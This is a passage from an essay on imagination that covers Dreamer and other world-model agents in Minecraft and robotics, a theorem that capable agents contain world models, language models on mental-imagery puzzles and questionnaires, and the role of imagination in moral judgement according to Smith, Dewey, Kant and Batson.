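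Now suppose the world model predicts that the player falls into lava and dies at step 2. Then c₂ is 0 and nothing after that point counts, so R₂ is 0, R₁ falls to 0.110, and the first action looks 1.89 worse than expected. The actor becomes less likely to take that action. The world model must first have learned from real play what lava does, but the actor can then learn from many imagined deaths.

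Dreamer does all of this while it is learning. When it plays, the actor chooses an action from the current state without looking ahead, so the finished skill works without imagination. The survey *World Models* (2026) separates agents that train a policy on imagined trajectories from agents that search through imagined trajectories before each decision, which is what planning usually means. MuZero, an earlier system, plans in this way. *Physical AI* (2026) explains that an error in the world model may lead a planner to pick a bad action now, while an agent like Dreamer may build the error into its policy.

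### Diamonds

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to obtain a series of items, each of which helps to make or reach the next, in a world that the game generates anew each time. Hafner and colleagues rewarded Dreamer for 12 such items and gave it no human examples. In all ten training runs, Dreamer found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 100 days of game time. The researchers also trained agents without a world model for comparison. The strongest of these got as far as an iron pickaxe, but none found a diamond.

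Hafner told Scientific American (2025) that Dreamer takes about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for an expert human. People already know a lot about trees, stones and tools when they start the game. The researchers also made the task easier by speeding up block breaking, which normally means holding down a button for hundreds of steps, and by letting Dreamer craft an item with a single command.

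In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap acknowledge that DreamerV3's world model is accurate only in narrow environments, because its architecture cannot fit the variety of the real world. Its successor, Dreamer 4, has a much larger world model, which learned from 2,541 hours of Minecraft gameplay video and a record of the players' mouse and keyboard actions. The agent first learned to copy the players. It then practised entirely inside the world model and did not play the game itself until the researchers tested it.

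In 1,000 test games of an hour each, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. The diamond rate is low, but the task was harder than DreamerV3's because it required over 20,000 ordinary mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues also compared Dreamer 4 with a version that had the same world model but had learned only by copying people. Dreamer 4, which had practised in imagination, did better, and its advantage was larger for harder items. This is good evidence that simulation helps, because the two agents differed only in whether they had practised this way.

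Dreamer 4's world model can also predict the effects of actions in places where its training data included no actions. In one experiment, the researchers trained it on Minecraft video but included the players' actions only for the ordinary part of the world. For two other regions, one full of lava and one of black towers, it had only the video. Its predictions there were still 76% to 80% as accurate as those of a model trained on all the actions, depending on the measure.

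Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, though, so a player who wanders off and comes back later may find that the place has changed. Items in the player's inventory sometimes blur or turn into other items. When a person played inside the model instead of the game, 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or rowing a boat, worked as they should. Five worked in the best earlier model, which tended to fill the scene with large structures that nobody had built.

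### World models in 2026

By 2026, researchers were using the same approach to train real robots. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that a robot policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in an average of 43.4% of trials across four tasks. Further training with feedback from a world model raised this to 75.1%. Practice in imagination can also reduce wear on the robot by replacing some of its real practice. In *WorldSample* (2026), a robot reached 95% success on an insertion task with half as many real steps as the comparison method, and on a sorting task with a third fewer.

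This works only if what succeeds in the model also succeeds in reality. *WoVR+* (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in its learned environment and on the real robot, though over only six combinations of task and policy. Training on imagined successes raised the robot's real success rate from 71% to 91% when each trial began from the same arrangement. When the starting arrangement varied at random, the rate rose less, from 72.7% to 76.6%.

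A world model can also generate a convincing video of the wrong action. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two models on four real-robot tasks. Training in an existing model, Ctrl-World, brought no improvement or a decline on two tasks, packing a box and collecting pens. Training in a version designed to follow the robot's commands more closely helped on all four. Each success rate comes from only 25 trials, so small differences mean little, but the rates were 12 to 24 percentage points higher with the second model. *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose world model predicts touch as well as sight, reports uneven gains. The weaker of its two policies improved from 11.2% to 19.1% on average but still never succeeded with a test tube or a Rubik's Cube.

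*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) gives a general reason for such results. As a policy improves, it starts to visit states the old policy never reached, and a fixed world model is most often wrong about those states. Errors then accumulate along the path. World models are therefore least reliable for working out what would happen if the agent did something new, which is where imagination would be most valuable.

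Genie 4, which Google DeepMind unveiled on 27 October 2026, produces the most striking pictures. It generates a scene from a written description, and users can walk around in it and change it as it runs. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*, the scene stays consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports that details still drift over longer runs and that sound and written text are often wrong. The article also describes an experiment in which a language model, Gemini 4 Argon, broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. This comes closer than DreamerV3 does to a person thinking through a job before starting it, although it takes two systems.

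### Must a capable agent contain a world model?

These results show that simulation is useful. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proving mathematically that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a predictive model of its environment, whether or not anyone built one into it.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between them never change. It also assumes that the agent has at least two actions, sees the complete state, and always does the same thing in the same circumstances. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest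 sequence. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to some depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem is that an observer can work out an estimate, P̂, purely from the agent's choices, with an error no greater than this:

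|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true value when the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and within 0.0075 when it can handle depth 10,001. An observer can therefore extract a more accurate model from a more capable agent.

In the proof, the agent faces a series of bets. Suppose a lever opens a door 70% of the time, and the agent has to pull it ten times. The agent chooses between two goals: that the door opens at most r times, or that it opens more than r times. Its first action commits it to one of them. If r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success, but if r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. A perfect agent therefore switches from "more than" to "at most" when r goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees the switch can conclude that the lever works between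 about 65% and 74% of the time. More pulls would narrow this range. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which widens it.

Richens and colleagues also tried the method on a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agent failed completely at some goals, which violates an assumption of the theorem. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, has since extended the proof to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, and shown that the agent needs to master far fewer goals.

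The requirement does not cover every kind of competence. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be perfect without anyone being able to extract a model from it, because it needs to know which action is best but not how likely each outcome is. The main proof also uses rather special bets. If an agent can always choose correctly between "at most 6" and "more than 6", its choices more or less reveal the probability, so it is not very surprising that we can recover it. It is less clear how much of a model we could extract from an agent that is good at ordinary tasks, such as cooking dinner, but bad at such bets.

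### Containing a model and using it

Even if we accept the theorem in full, it does not show that a capable agent imagines anything. It requires only that the agent's choices carry the information. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal, state and stage of progress would meet that condition. An observer could find the lever's 70% in it by comparing the entries for r = 6 and r = 7. But an agent that used the table would only look up one line and act. It would never represent the door as open while the door was shut. Richens and colleagues accept this limit, writing that they prove the existence of a model in the policy, "not its specific use".

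Nobody could build such a table for a rich environment, because the number of possible goals grows too quickly. A real agent has to store what it knows in a more compact form, and a model it can run forward is an obvious candidate. Very general agents will therefore plausibly simulate, but this is a guess about engineering and not part of the proof.

In an older, opposing tradition, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by responding to what it senses, without representing the world internally. Agents without an explicit world model have since become quite capable. VPT, which OpenAI trained to copy human players and then improved by reinforcement learning, found diamonds in Minecraft before Dreamer did. The people it copied had presumably planned ahead, so its success may still depend partly on imagination. More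 recently, the robot policy π0.5, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements, succeeded in roughly 60% of trials in both *Achieve What You Imagined* and *Physical Canvas* without having practised in a world model.

These agents show that competence requires neither a separate part for predicting the future nor training on imagined trajectories. They don't refute the theorem, because they may have learned a model without anyone intending it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that some researchers define "world model" broadly enough to include what an ordinary policy implicitly contains. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that some of these agents learn such models and may even plan with them.

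Researchers can test whether an agent uses a model by changing the model. If they find the part of a network that represents a door as shut, alter it to represent the door as open, and see the agent walk towards the door, then the representation guides the agent's behaviour. To show that the agent is simulating, they would also have to find states that it represents before they happen, and show that altering those representations changes its choice. Until someone does this for an agent, extracting a model from it shows what the agent knows, but not whether it ever considers what is absent.

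### What kind of imagination does Dreamer have?

DreamerV3 runs its world model forward from a real state, through events that have not happened, and changes its behaviour according to the result. This is simulation as defined at the start, which takes more than having a model. DreamerV3 also solves Leslie's problem of the banana and the telephone by keeping the real and the imagined apart. Its world model learns only from real play, so it does not come to predict diamonds on the grass, however often it imagines them there.

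Dreamer keeps real and imagined experience separate in a different way from a child. Its training program uses real and imagined trajectories for different purposes, but the actor receives both kinds of state in the same format, with nothing to mark one as imagined. Dreamer therefore has a safeguard against confusing the two, but nothing that corresponds to a child's knowledge that she is pretending.

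Dreamer is also limited in what it can imagine. It can represent what would happen if it acted differently, but it cannot suppose that wood is harder than stone and work out what would follow. It also doesn't take anyone else's point of view. Even Genie 3, with its much richer scenes, had trouble with several independent agents in one place, according to Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*.

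Hafner and colleagues set Dreamer's goal of obtaining a diamond and chose which items would earn a reward along the way. For Dreamer 4, they also supplied the sequence of tasks that leads to a diamond. Genie 3 only generates the consequences of what the agent in it does, and doesn't represent a goal. Dreamer can find new and sometimes surprising ways to reach its goal, but it cannot imagine that a different goal would be better.

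Some people would say that "imagination" is only a metaphor here. A weather service's computer also runs a model forward from the present state of the world, and nobody says it imagines tomorrow's storm. On this view, Dreamer computes numbers that its designers call imagined, and the word makes the program sound more like a mind than it is.

Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes, not by what it is made of. The weather computer has no choices for its forecast to guide, whereas Dreamer's forecasts change what Dreamer does. If a person avoided a cliff path because she had thought through what would happen if she slipped, we would say that she had used her imagination, and Dreamer's avoidance of lava has a similar explanation. The critic can answer that the woman also dreads the fall, chooses when to think about it, and wants to live, while Dreamer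 runs its trajectories on a schedule and has only a number to maximise.

Both sides have a point, because the functionalist is talking about simulation and the sceptic about mental imagery. The functionalist is right that Dreamer simulates, since simulation is a task and Dreamer performs it. Calling this a metaphor would suggest that something is missing without saying what. The sceptic has the better case on imagery, which is an experience, because the fact that Dreamer's predictions guide its actions is no evidence that it experiences them. Hafner and colleagues have to turn Dreamer 4's states into pictures to see what it has imagined, but the agent learns just as well without those pictures.

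## Language models on a test of mental imagery

Psychologists cannot see what another person pictures, so they look for problems that people seem able to solve only by picturing something. In 2025 two researchers gave one such problem to language models, which work mainly with text, and a few of the models did better than people. This could mean that the models have mental imagery, or that the problem can be solved without it.

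### A D, a J and an umbrella

In *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery* (1989), Finke, Pinker and Farah asked students to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, place a capital J at the bottom, and say what the result looked like. The answer is an umbrella. The rotated D forms the dome, with its straight side underneath, and the J forms the hooked handle.

Finke and colleagues designed the task to answer an earlier experiment by Chambers and Reisberg, which used a drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. People who had seen one of the animals tried to find the other in their memory of the drawing. None succeeded until they had drawn the figure on paper. Chambers and Reisberg concluded that a mental image is only an interpretation, such as "a duck", and contains no uninterpreted shape in which to see something else. If they were right, nobody should discover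 an umbrella in an imagined D and J, because nothing in the meaning of either letter suggests one.

Twelve students tried six of these sequences. They guessed after every step, so that the researchers could tell whether anyone had anticipated the answer, and afterwards they drew what they had imagined. Eleven drew the umbrella figure correctly, and ten of those eleven had named it, none before adding the J. But the umbrella and a musical note were the two easiest items. Across all six sequences, students named the object in 48% of the trials in which they had carried out the steps correctly. In a similar experiment, students got the steps badly wrong in 14 trials and never named the right object in those trials, so the correct answers probably came from the images rather than from guessing.

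### Pictures or sentences?

These results bear on a long dispute about the format of mental images. The psychologist Stephen Kosslyn held that they are picture-like, with parts that stand for the parts of an object and preserve the distances between them. Zenon Pylyshyn held that they are sentence-like descriptions, such as "a curve above a horizontal line", which the mind stores in some inner code. He argued that we can learn little about how the brain stores an image from the feeling of looking at a picture.

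The best-known evidence that mental images are like pictures comes from mental rotation. When people decide whether two drawings show the same object from different angles, they take longer the larger the angle, as if they were turning the object in their minds at a steady speed. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) treats mental rotation as hard to do in language, because a continuous turn is difficult to break up into words. Pylyshyn argued that people may take longer because they know a real object takes longer to turn further, and are simply acting out what they know. Kirby and Kosslyn, in *Thinking Visually*, thought the debate had gone on long enough to set aside objections of principle and leave the remaining questions to experiments.

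The umbrella experiment is weaker evidence for mental pictures than it seems. Finke and colleagues compare two machines that point cameras at a checkerboard. Both record the pattern and store a note that it contains, say, an X. After the board is taken away, one machine keeps its recording and the other keeps only the note. Only the first can later work out whether the pattern also contained a tilted plus sign. People who find the umbrella must be like the first machine, so their images contain information about shape as well as meaning.

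But a sufficiently detailed description contains that information too. Suppose a program stores the D as a list of points. The D's straight side runs from (−1, −1) to (−1, 1), and its curve bulges out to (1, 0). A 90-degree turn to the left moves every point (x, y) to (−y, x). The straight side then runs along the bottom, from (1, −1) to (−1, −1), and the bulge is at the top, at (0, 1). The J hangs from (0, −1). The program has used only arithmetic to work out that there is a dome above a hooked handle. Slezak also questions the experiment's methods in *Can Images Be Rotated and Inspected?*

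### Sixty puzzles for people and models

McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, gave language models 12 of the original puzzles and 48 new ones, which the models could not have seen in training. In one new puzzle, the solver imagines two capital Bs, mirrors the left one, slides them together until their straight sides overlap, and attaches a small v to the top, producing a butterfly. A hundred people each listened to recordings of 15 puzzles and answered without drawing.

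Many of the figures have several reasonable names. McCarty and Morales therefore asked 376 other people to rate how well each answer described a drawing of the final figure, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely). These raters tended to rate literal answers highly, such as "bd" for a b pressed against a d. To correct for this, McCarty and Morales averaged the ratings with their own, so the scores depend partly on the judgement of two people who knew the intended answers.

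| Who took the test | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.35 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, drawing each step | 2.77 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 2.04 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 clearly beat the human average. The evidence that o3 did is weaker. McCarty and Morales made 18 comparisons, any of which could have come out significant by chance, so they lowered the threshold for p from 0.05 to 0.0028. They list o3 among the models that outperformed people, but its p value was 0.0067, which is above that threshold. None of the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, matched the human average, and Qwen 3 came last.

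McCarty and Morales also gave the human participants a standard questionnaire on how vividly they picture things. People who reported more vivid imagery did slightly worse on the puzzles (r = −0.17), though a correlation this weak could easily be chance (p = 0.094). We might expect them to do better if the puzzles required looking at a mental picture. One participant who reported no visual imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred. These results make the test a doubtful measure of mental imagery, but they don't show that people solve the puzzles without pictures, because a faint picture can still be accurate.

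### How do the models do it?

McCarty and Morales consider three explanations. The model may reason purely in sentences, using what people have written about the shapes of letters and objects. It may reason in sentences but also draw on visual knowledge acquired from training on images. Or it may form something like a picture and inspect it.

They favour language partly because the models gained so much from reasoning, which means writing out intermediate steps before answering. GPT-5's score rose from 2.04 with minimal reasoning to 2.53, 2.97 and then 3.35 as they allowed it to reason more. This fits a model that updates a description step by step, but each written step could also update an inner picture.

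Their other evidence is that o3 did worse when it had to draw each step with an image generator and take the drawings into account, though drawings might have helped if the task depended on picturing. This is little evidence about whether o3 has pictures of its own, because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes. A person who could picture the umbrella well would also do worse if she had to rely on someone else's bad drawings.

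Researchers can test whether training on images matters by comparing two models that differ only in that training. McCarty and Morales came close to this with Qwen 3 and Qwen 3 VL, a version that accepts images. Qwen 3 VL scored higher, 1.99 against 1.58, but the difference was not significant and both scores were poor. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) makes a similar comparison on another task, in which models read the source code for a drawing and count each kind of shape in it. Models with visual training did about as well as their text-only counterparts, and both did far worse than models that were given the drawing itself. Visual training evidently did not teach these models to picture what they read. Because they mostly failed, the comparison doesn't show how a more successful model succeeds.

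To test whether a model uses pictures, researchers would have to look inside it. They could search for a stage of processing at which neighbouring parts of the umbrella have neighbouring representations, move the handle there, and see whether the answer changes. They could also check whether the model needs more steps to turn a letter through 150 degrees than through 30. Turning a picture gradually would take more steps for a larger angle, while a formula like the one above takes the same work for every angle. Nobody outside the companies can examine GPT-5 or Gemini this way. Outsiders can examine the open-weight models, but those models failed the test.

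McCarty and Morales also left out a simpler control. They could give the models the same letters with different instructions for arranging them, so that the parts no longer form the object, and see how often the models still name it. A model could notice a J and a curve among the original instructions and guess "umbrella" without working out where anything goes. McCarty and Morales tried to write puzzles that nobody could solve before the last step, but unlike Finke and colleagues, they did not ask for guesses along the way.

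### Shapes that are harder to describe

Newer models have replaced all those that McCarty and Morales tested. In later work on different tasks, language models did less well. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (Hayashi and Hirata, 2026) used 40 problems in which a model sees a stack of cubes and must say which of three other stacks is not a rotation of it. GPT-5.2 got 50% right, compared with about 79% for people and 33% for guessing.

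Hayashi and Hirata then gave the model a tool that stored each stack in three dimensions, turned it on command and returned a picture of the result, so the model no longer had to imagine the rotation. GPT-5.2 still scored only 50% to 62.5%, and the later GPT-5.4 scored 45% to 52%. When the tool could also reset the stacks to a standard position, where matching stacks looked identical, GPT-5.2 scored as high as 97.5%, so it could compare two matching views but was bad at finding them.

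The models fail the cube problems partly because of poor perception. Hayashi and Hirata showed GPT-5.2 pairs of pictures in which an object had turned by 15 degrees, and it named the direction correctly in only one of six cases. A person who could not see which way an object had turned would also fail the cube problems, however good her imagination. So the study doesn't isolate imagery, but it shows that these models use pictures poorly even when given them. That makes it less likely that they solve the letter puzzles by inspecting pictures of their own.

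The letter puzzles are also unusually easy to put into words. *MentisOculi* (2026), a set of visual reasoning problems for AI models, classes the test in *Artificial Phantasia* as purely linguistic. Its own problems are much harder to describe because they use complicated shapes, fine detail and movements that do not fit a grid. Plenty of text describes what a D looks like, but very little describes a particular heap of cubes from a particular angle. If the models rely on descriptions, we would expect them to do well on letters and badly on cubes, as they did.

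Descriptions can carry a lot of visual information, though. In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), text-only models wrote plans for pictures, and an image generator drew them. Some plans described a scene well enough that its structure was still recognisable in the drawing. The study presents this as a measure of planning in words, not as evidence of private mental imagery.

McCarty and Morales also raise the possibility that imagery is two abilities. The two are object imagery, which represents how a thing looks, including its colour and texture, and spatial imagery, which represents where its parts are and how they move. Some patients with brain damage lose object imagery but keep spatial imagery. A language model might likewise represent that the dome is above the handle without representing how either looks. This would explain its success with the umbrella, but Hayashi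 and Hirata's results suggest that any such spatial ability is quite limited.

### Do models rate their images as people do?

In *Psychological Imagination Networks Show Cross-Population Centrality and Clustering Alignment in Humans*, Ranjan and Odegaard (2025) use a different method and reach a much more negative conclusion about language models. They analysed 2,743 completed questionnaires from Florida, Poland and London. One questionnaire asks people to rate how vividly they can picture 32 details of everyday scenes, such as a rainbow in a sunrise scene. The other has 21 items covering seven kinds of experience, including sounds, smells and emotions.

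The researchers turned each group's ratings into a network in which each point is an imagined item. A line joins two items if people who rate one as vivid also tend to rate the other as vivid, after accounting for their ratings of all the other items. An item with many strong links is central to the network, and items with strong links to one another form a cluster.

Six open-weight models from the Gemma and Llama families then answered the same questionnaires. Ranjan and Odegaard gave each model 200 invented personalities and several descriptions of how good its imagery was, then chose 600 sets of answers so that the totals varied roughly as they do among people. On the visual questionnaire, the items that were central for one human group tended to be central for another, with a median correlation of 0.66. The median correlation between models and people was only 0.13. Some of the human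 groups overlap, which inflates the first figure, but the Florida and Poland groups share no participants and still correlate at about 0.60.

Human ratings on the visual questionnaire formed four to six clusters, which partly matched the questionnaire's scenes. When the models answered each item separately, the ratings from five of the six formed a single cluster. Ranjan and Odegaard suggest that people's ratings cluster this way because people draw on the same memories for related scenes, and that a model trained on text has no such memories.

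The study's design may have produced part of this result. Telling a model that its imagery is extremely vivid, or that it has none, will push all its ratings up or down together, which alone could merge the items into one cluster. When the models could see their earlier answers, one of them reached a clustering agreement of 0.30 with people on the visual questionnaire, within the range of 0.27 to 0.40 found between the human groups. On this scale, 1 means identical clusters and 0 means no better than chance.

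The two studies' results are compatible. Ranjan and Odegaard use Balaban and Ullman's distinction between the "physics" of a mental simulation (where things are and what they do) and its "graphics" (how they look). The umbrella puzzle is about physics, because a solver only needs to know how the parts fit together, while the questionnaires are about graphics. A model could therefore do well on the puzzle and still give questionnaire ratings that follow no human pattern. Even among people, those who reported more vivid imagery were no better at the puzzles.

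The studies also tested different models. Only leading commercial systems beat people at the puzzles, and Ranjan and Odegaard tested none of those. Open-weight models did badly in both studies. Neither study shows whether a model experiences an image. A model can answer correctly without experiencing one, and it can rate a sunrise as "perfectly vivid" because it has learned how people answer such questions.

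### Coherent contexts instead of pictures

Vityaev and Mantsivoda (2025) argue in *Don't Forget Imagination!* that language models lack a more important kind of imagination than the ability to form mental pictures. This "cognitive imagination" provides a coherent system of concepts and causal links to think within. Someone planning a dinner, for example, keeps in mind who is coming, what they eat and how long the oven takes, and checks each new idea against all of it. Vityaev and Mantsivoda think people constantly return to such a context to check their reasoning, whereas a language model produces answers from a black box. They propose building AI systems that store facts and probable causes explicitly, in a form that people can inspect and that rules out contradictory predictions.

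Their evidence about humans is weak. They cite the well-known drawing that looks like either a young girl or an old woman, but never both at once, to show that people keep each context consistent and switch between them. But this example involves seeing a drawing, and when Chambers and Reisberg asked people to make such a switch with an imagined duck-rabbit figure, nobody could. Vityaev and Mantsivoda also did no experiment on language models, though they asked ChatGPT to explain how causal relations are connected to imagination. They declared everything in its answer true, which is hard to reconcile with their claim.

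The letter puzzles are a modest test of this claim. To reach the butterfly, a solver has to remember when joining the two Bs that the left one now faces the other way, and a mistake at any step usually makes the answer wrong. If Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were not just guessing from the letters, they kept a small context coherent through up to four steps. GPT-5's fall to 2.04 with minimal reasoning suggests that it does this largely by writing the context down. This is a kind of checking against a context, though it happens in text rather than in a separate model of the situation.

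These contexts are tiny, however, and nothing in them causes anything else. The imagination networks don't show whether someone can keep a complicated story consistent, because a person could do so perfectly even if her vividness ratings formed no clusters. A fairer test would measure supposition by giving a model a long story in which, say, iron floats. Much later, the testers would ask what happens when a character drops her keys into a pond, and whether she could cross it on an iron door. If the model's answers contradicted each other more and more as the story grew, while people's did not, Vityaev and Mantsivoda would have good evidence for their claim.

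## Adam Smith's brother on the rack: imagination in moral judgement

The cases so far have concerned intelligence, but the strong thesis is that moral judgement needs imagination too. The best-known argument for this is in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), by the Scottish philosopher Adam Smith. He asks us to think of our brother on the rack while we stand by in comfort. We can see his face and hear him scream, but we don't feel his pain. Smith thinks we can still form an idea of it, and that the way we do so explains how we tell right from wrong.

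### From the rack to right and wrong

The argument has five steps:

1. Our senses tell us only about our own condition. However close we stand, we never feel what our brother feels.
2. We can therefore form an idea of his pain only by imagining what we would feel in his place.
3. When we imagine this vividly, we start to feel something similar, though weaker. Smith calls this "sympathy", and he uses the word for sharing any feeling, including joy.
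4. We approve of a person's feelings, and of what he does because of them, when we imagine his situation and find that we feel as he does. If our brother screams on the rack, we go along with him. If he screams at a pinprick, we can't, and we think he is making too much of it.
5. Our sympathy favours ourselves and those close to us. We correct it by imagining how someone who knew the facts and had no stake in the matter would feel. Smith calls this imagined person the impartial spectator.

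The word "only" makes step 2 a claim of necessity. Step 4, that approving of someone consists in sympathising with him, extends the claim to morality. If both steps are right, imagination is part of moral judgement. Step 3 is a generalisation about human psychology and could have exceptions.

But step 2 does not follow from step 1. If we can't feel our brother's pain, we need some indirect way of knowing about it, and imagination is only one candidate. Another, proposed by theory theory, is to infer his pain from what we know about bodies and behaviour. A surgeon who has never broken a bone knows which fractures hurt most because her patients have told her. Smith could reply that she knows how much they hurt but not what the pain is like. That seems right, and it may be all he meant, since he writes about forming an idea of "the manner in which they are affected". To judge that the torturer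 must stop, though, we only need to know that the rack hurts terribly.

Smith weakens step 4 himself. He describes a stranger who passes us in the street in great distress, having just learned that his father is dead. We approve of his grief even if we are busy and feel almost nothing. Smith explains that we know from experience how much sorrow such a loss brings, and that we would share it if we took the time to consider his situation. So we can approve of his grief without imagining his situation at that moment, as long as we have sympathised with people like him before. On this account, we need imagination to develop moral judgement, but not every time we use it.

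### Three jobs for imagination

Smith holds that we use imagination to put ourselves in another person's place. The poet Percy Bysshe Shelley made a larger claim for it in *A Defence of Poetry*, written in 1821. He held that "the great instrument of moral good is the imagination", and that poetry improves people by strengthening their imagination, much as exercise strengthens a limb. But Shelley was describing what it takes to be "greatly good", and someone could fall well short of that and still judge correctly that she ought to repay a debt.

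The American philosopher John Dewey gave imagination a different role. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he described deliberation as a dramatic rehearsal of competing courses of action. A person begins to deliberate when she can no longer rely on habit to decide what to do. She imagines doing one thing, notices where it leads and how she responds, and then tries another, until she finds a course she is ready to take. Rehearsal is safe because "an act tried out in imagination is not final or fatal". Dreamer's imagined deaths in lava are safe for the same reason. But Dreamer's designers chose its goal, whereas Dewey thought that people often find out what they care about while rehearsing.

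A third job of imagination is to conceive goods that nobody has yet recognised. Michael Nielsen (2026), in *The Unimagined Good*, complains that people usually see moral choice as choosing the best option from a list, such as the best charity or career, and forget that someone had to think of the options. His main example is Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey. In 379 Gregory preached the first known unequivocal condemnation of slavery, arguing that nobody can own a being made in God's image. Earlier writers had urged masters to treat slaves humanely, but had not questioned slavery itself. Almost everyone ignored Gregory, and by Nielsen's estimate about 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea.

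Nielsen's modern example is giving a kidney to a stranger. In 1998 an American nurse, Joyce Roush, heard about a new and easier operation for donors and told the surgeon that she wanted to give a kidney to anyone who needed one. The many donors he had met had all been helping a relative or friend. Roush was not quite the first to donate to a stranger, but after news of her operation in 1999 more than 50 people called the hospital to volunteer. The operation kills about 1 donor in 4,000, and Zell Kravinsky, a businessman who donated in 2003, argued that someone who refuses to donate therefore values his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. This calculation assumes that the stranger will otherwise die and leaves out everything the donor loses or suffers short of death. Nielsen has no good answer to Kravinsky and admits that he still doesn't want to donate.

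An ordinary decision can involve all of these jobs. Suppose a man is wondering whether to make his 84-year-old mother stop driving, because she has scraped two parked cars since the spring. He first tries to put himself in her place. He pictures her waiting for a bus at the bottom of the hill and asking for lifts from friends she has always driven, and he thinks she would mind the asking more.

He then rehearses what he might do. If he hides the keys, she will find the spare set and stop trusting him. If he says nothing, by November she will be driving past the primary school in the dark. If he involves her doctor, she will feel ambushed.

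So far he has been weighing her safety against her independence. Then he thinks of a third consideration, that she might want to decide for herself, while she still can, how her driving will end. He could ask her now what would convince her to stop, and whose word she would accept. Other families have surely made such agreements, so he has not discovered a new good as Gregory did, but he could not have chosen this option until he thought of it.

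### Kant's unsympathetic benefactor

Immanuel Kant gives a counterexample to Smith in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He describes a generous man whose own grief has extinguished all his sympathy for others, but who still helps them because he thinks it is his duty. Kant holds that the man's generosity has real moral worth only now that he acts from duty. Even if we doubt this, we can accept that he judges correctly that he should help. He makes this judgement without feeling anything of what the others feel, so moral judgement does not always consist in sympathy.

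The benefactor still needs some imagination, because Kant's way of testing duties seems to require it. To test a maxim, the rule on which he acts, a person considers whether he could will that everyone acted on it. For example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it by promising to repay it, though he doesn't intend to. He supposes that everyone in need makes such promises. In that world, nobody would believe them, so his own promise would get him nothing. He can't consistently will both the promise and that world, so he must not make the promise.

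To reach this result, he has to reason about a world that does not exist, which is supposition. He may also need simulation to predict how lenders would behave. A follower of Kant could rightly reply that the man is only looking for a contradiction and need not picture any lenders. The test therefore needs no mental imagery, but it still needs supposition, whether or not that counts as imagination.

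The benefactor also has to find out what would help. He could imagine the situation of the people he wants to help, but he could also ask them, which is often more reliable. In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant advised people not to avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons, because the sympathy such places arouse can move us to do what the thought of duty alone might not. This supports the claim that imagination helps people to act well, but not the claim that they need it to judge.

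### Sheri Summers and the waiting list

Imagining themselves in someone's place can also lead people to act unfairly. In 1995 the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues played participants an interview with Sheri Summers, a ten-year-old with a painful terminal illness. She was fictional, but the participants did not know that. A charity called the Quality Life Foundation could make her life more comfortable, but she was on a waiting list behind other terminally ill children with higher priority.

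Before the interview, the researchers told some participants to imagine the child's feelings: "Try to feel the full impact of what this child has been through" (Hot Air, *Why empathy is bad*, 2016). They told the others to "take an objective perspective to what is described" (The American Scholar, *Feeling No Pain*). They then let everyone choose whether to move Sheri up the list, which would make the other children wait longer. About three-quarters of those who had imagined her feelings chose to move her, compared with one-third of those who had stayed objective.

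This is a large difference, but the experiment does not show that imagining Sheri's feelings changed anyone's idea of what was fair. In a companion experiment, participants assigned tasks to other people, and those who had imagined one person's troubles were more likely to favour that person. Afterwards, those who had shown favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral. If the same was true of those who moved Sheri, imagination gave them a motive that competed with their moral judgement and often outweighed it.

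We also don't know which instruction made the difference. McCullough (2019), in *Empathy*, points out that experiments of this kind need a third group that gets no instruction. Without one, we can't tell whether imagining raises people's concern above its usual level or whether staying objective lowers it. If people imagine a sick child's feelings without being told to, we should expect them to show favouritism normally and to need effort to be fair.

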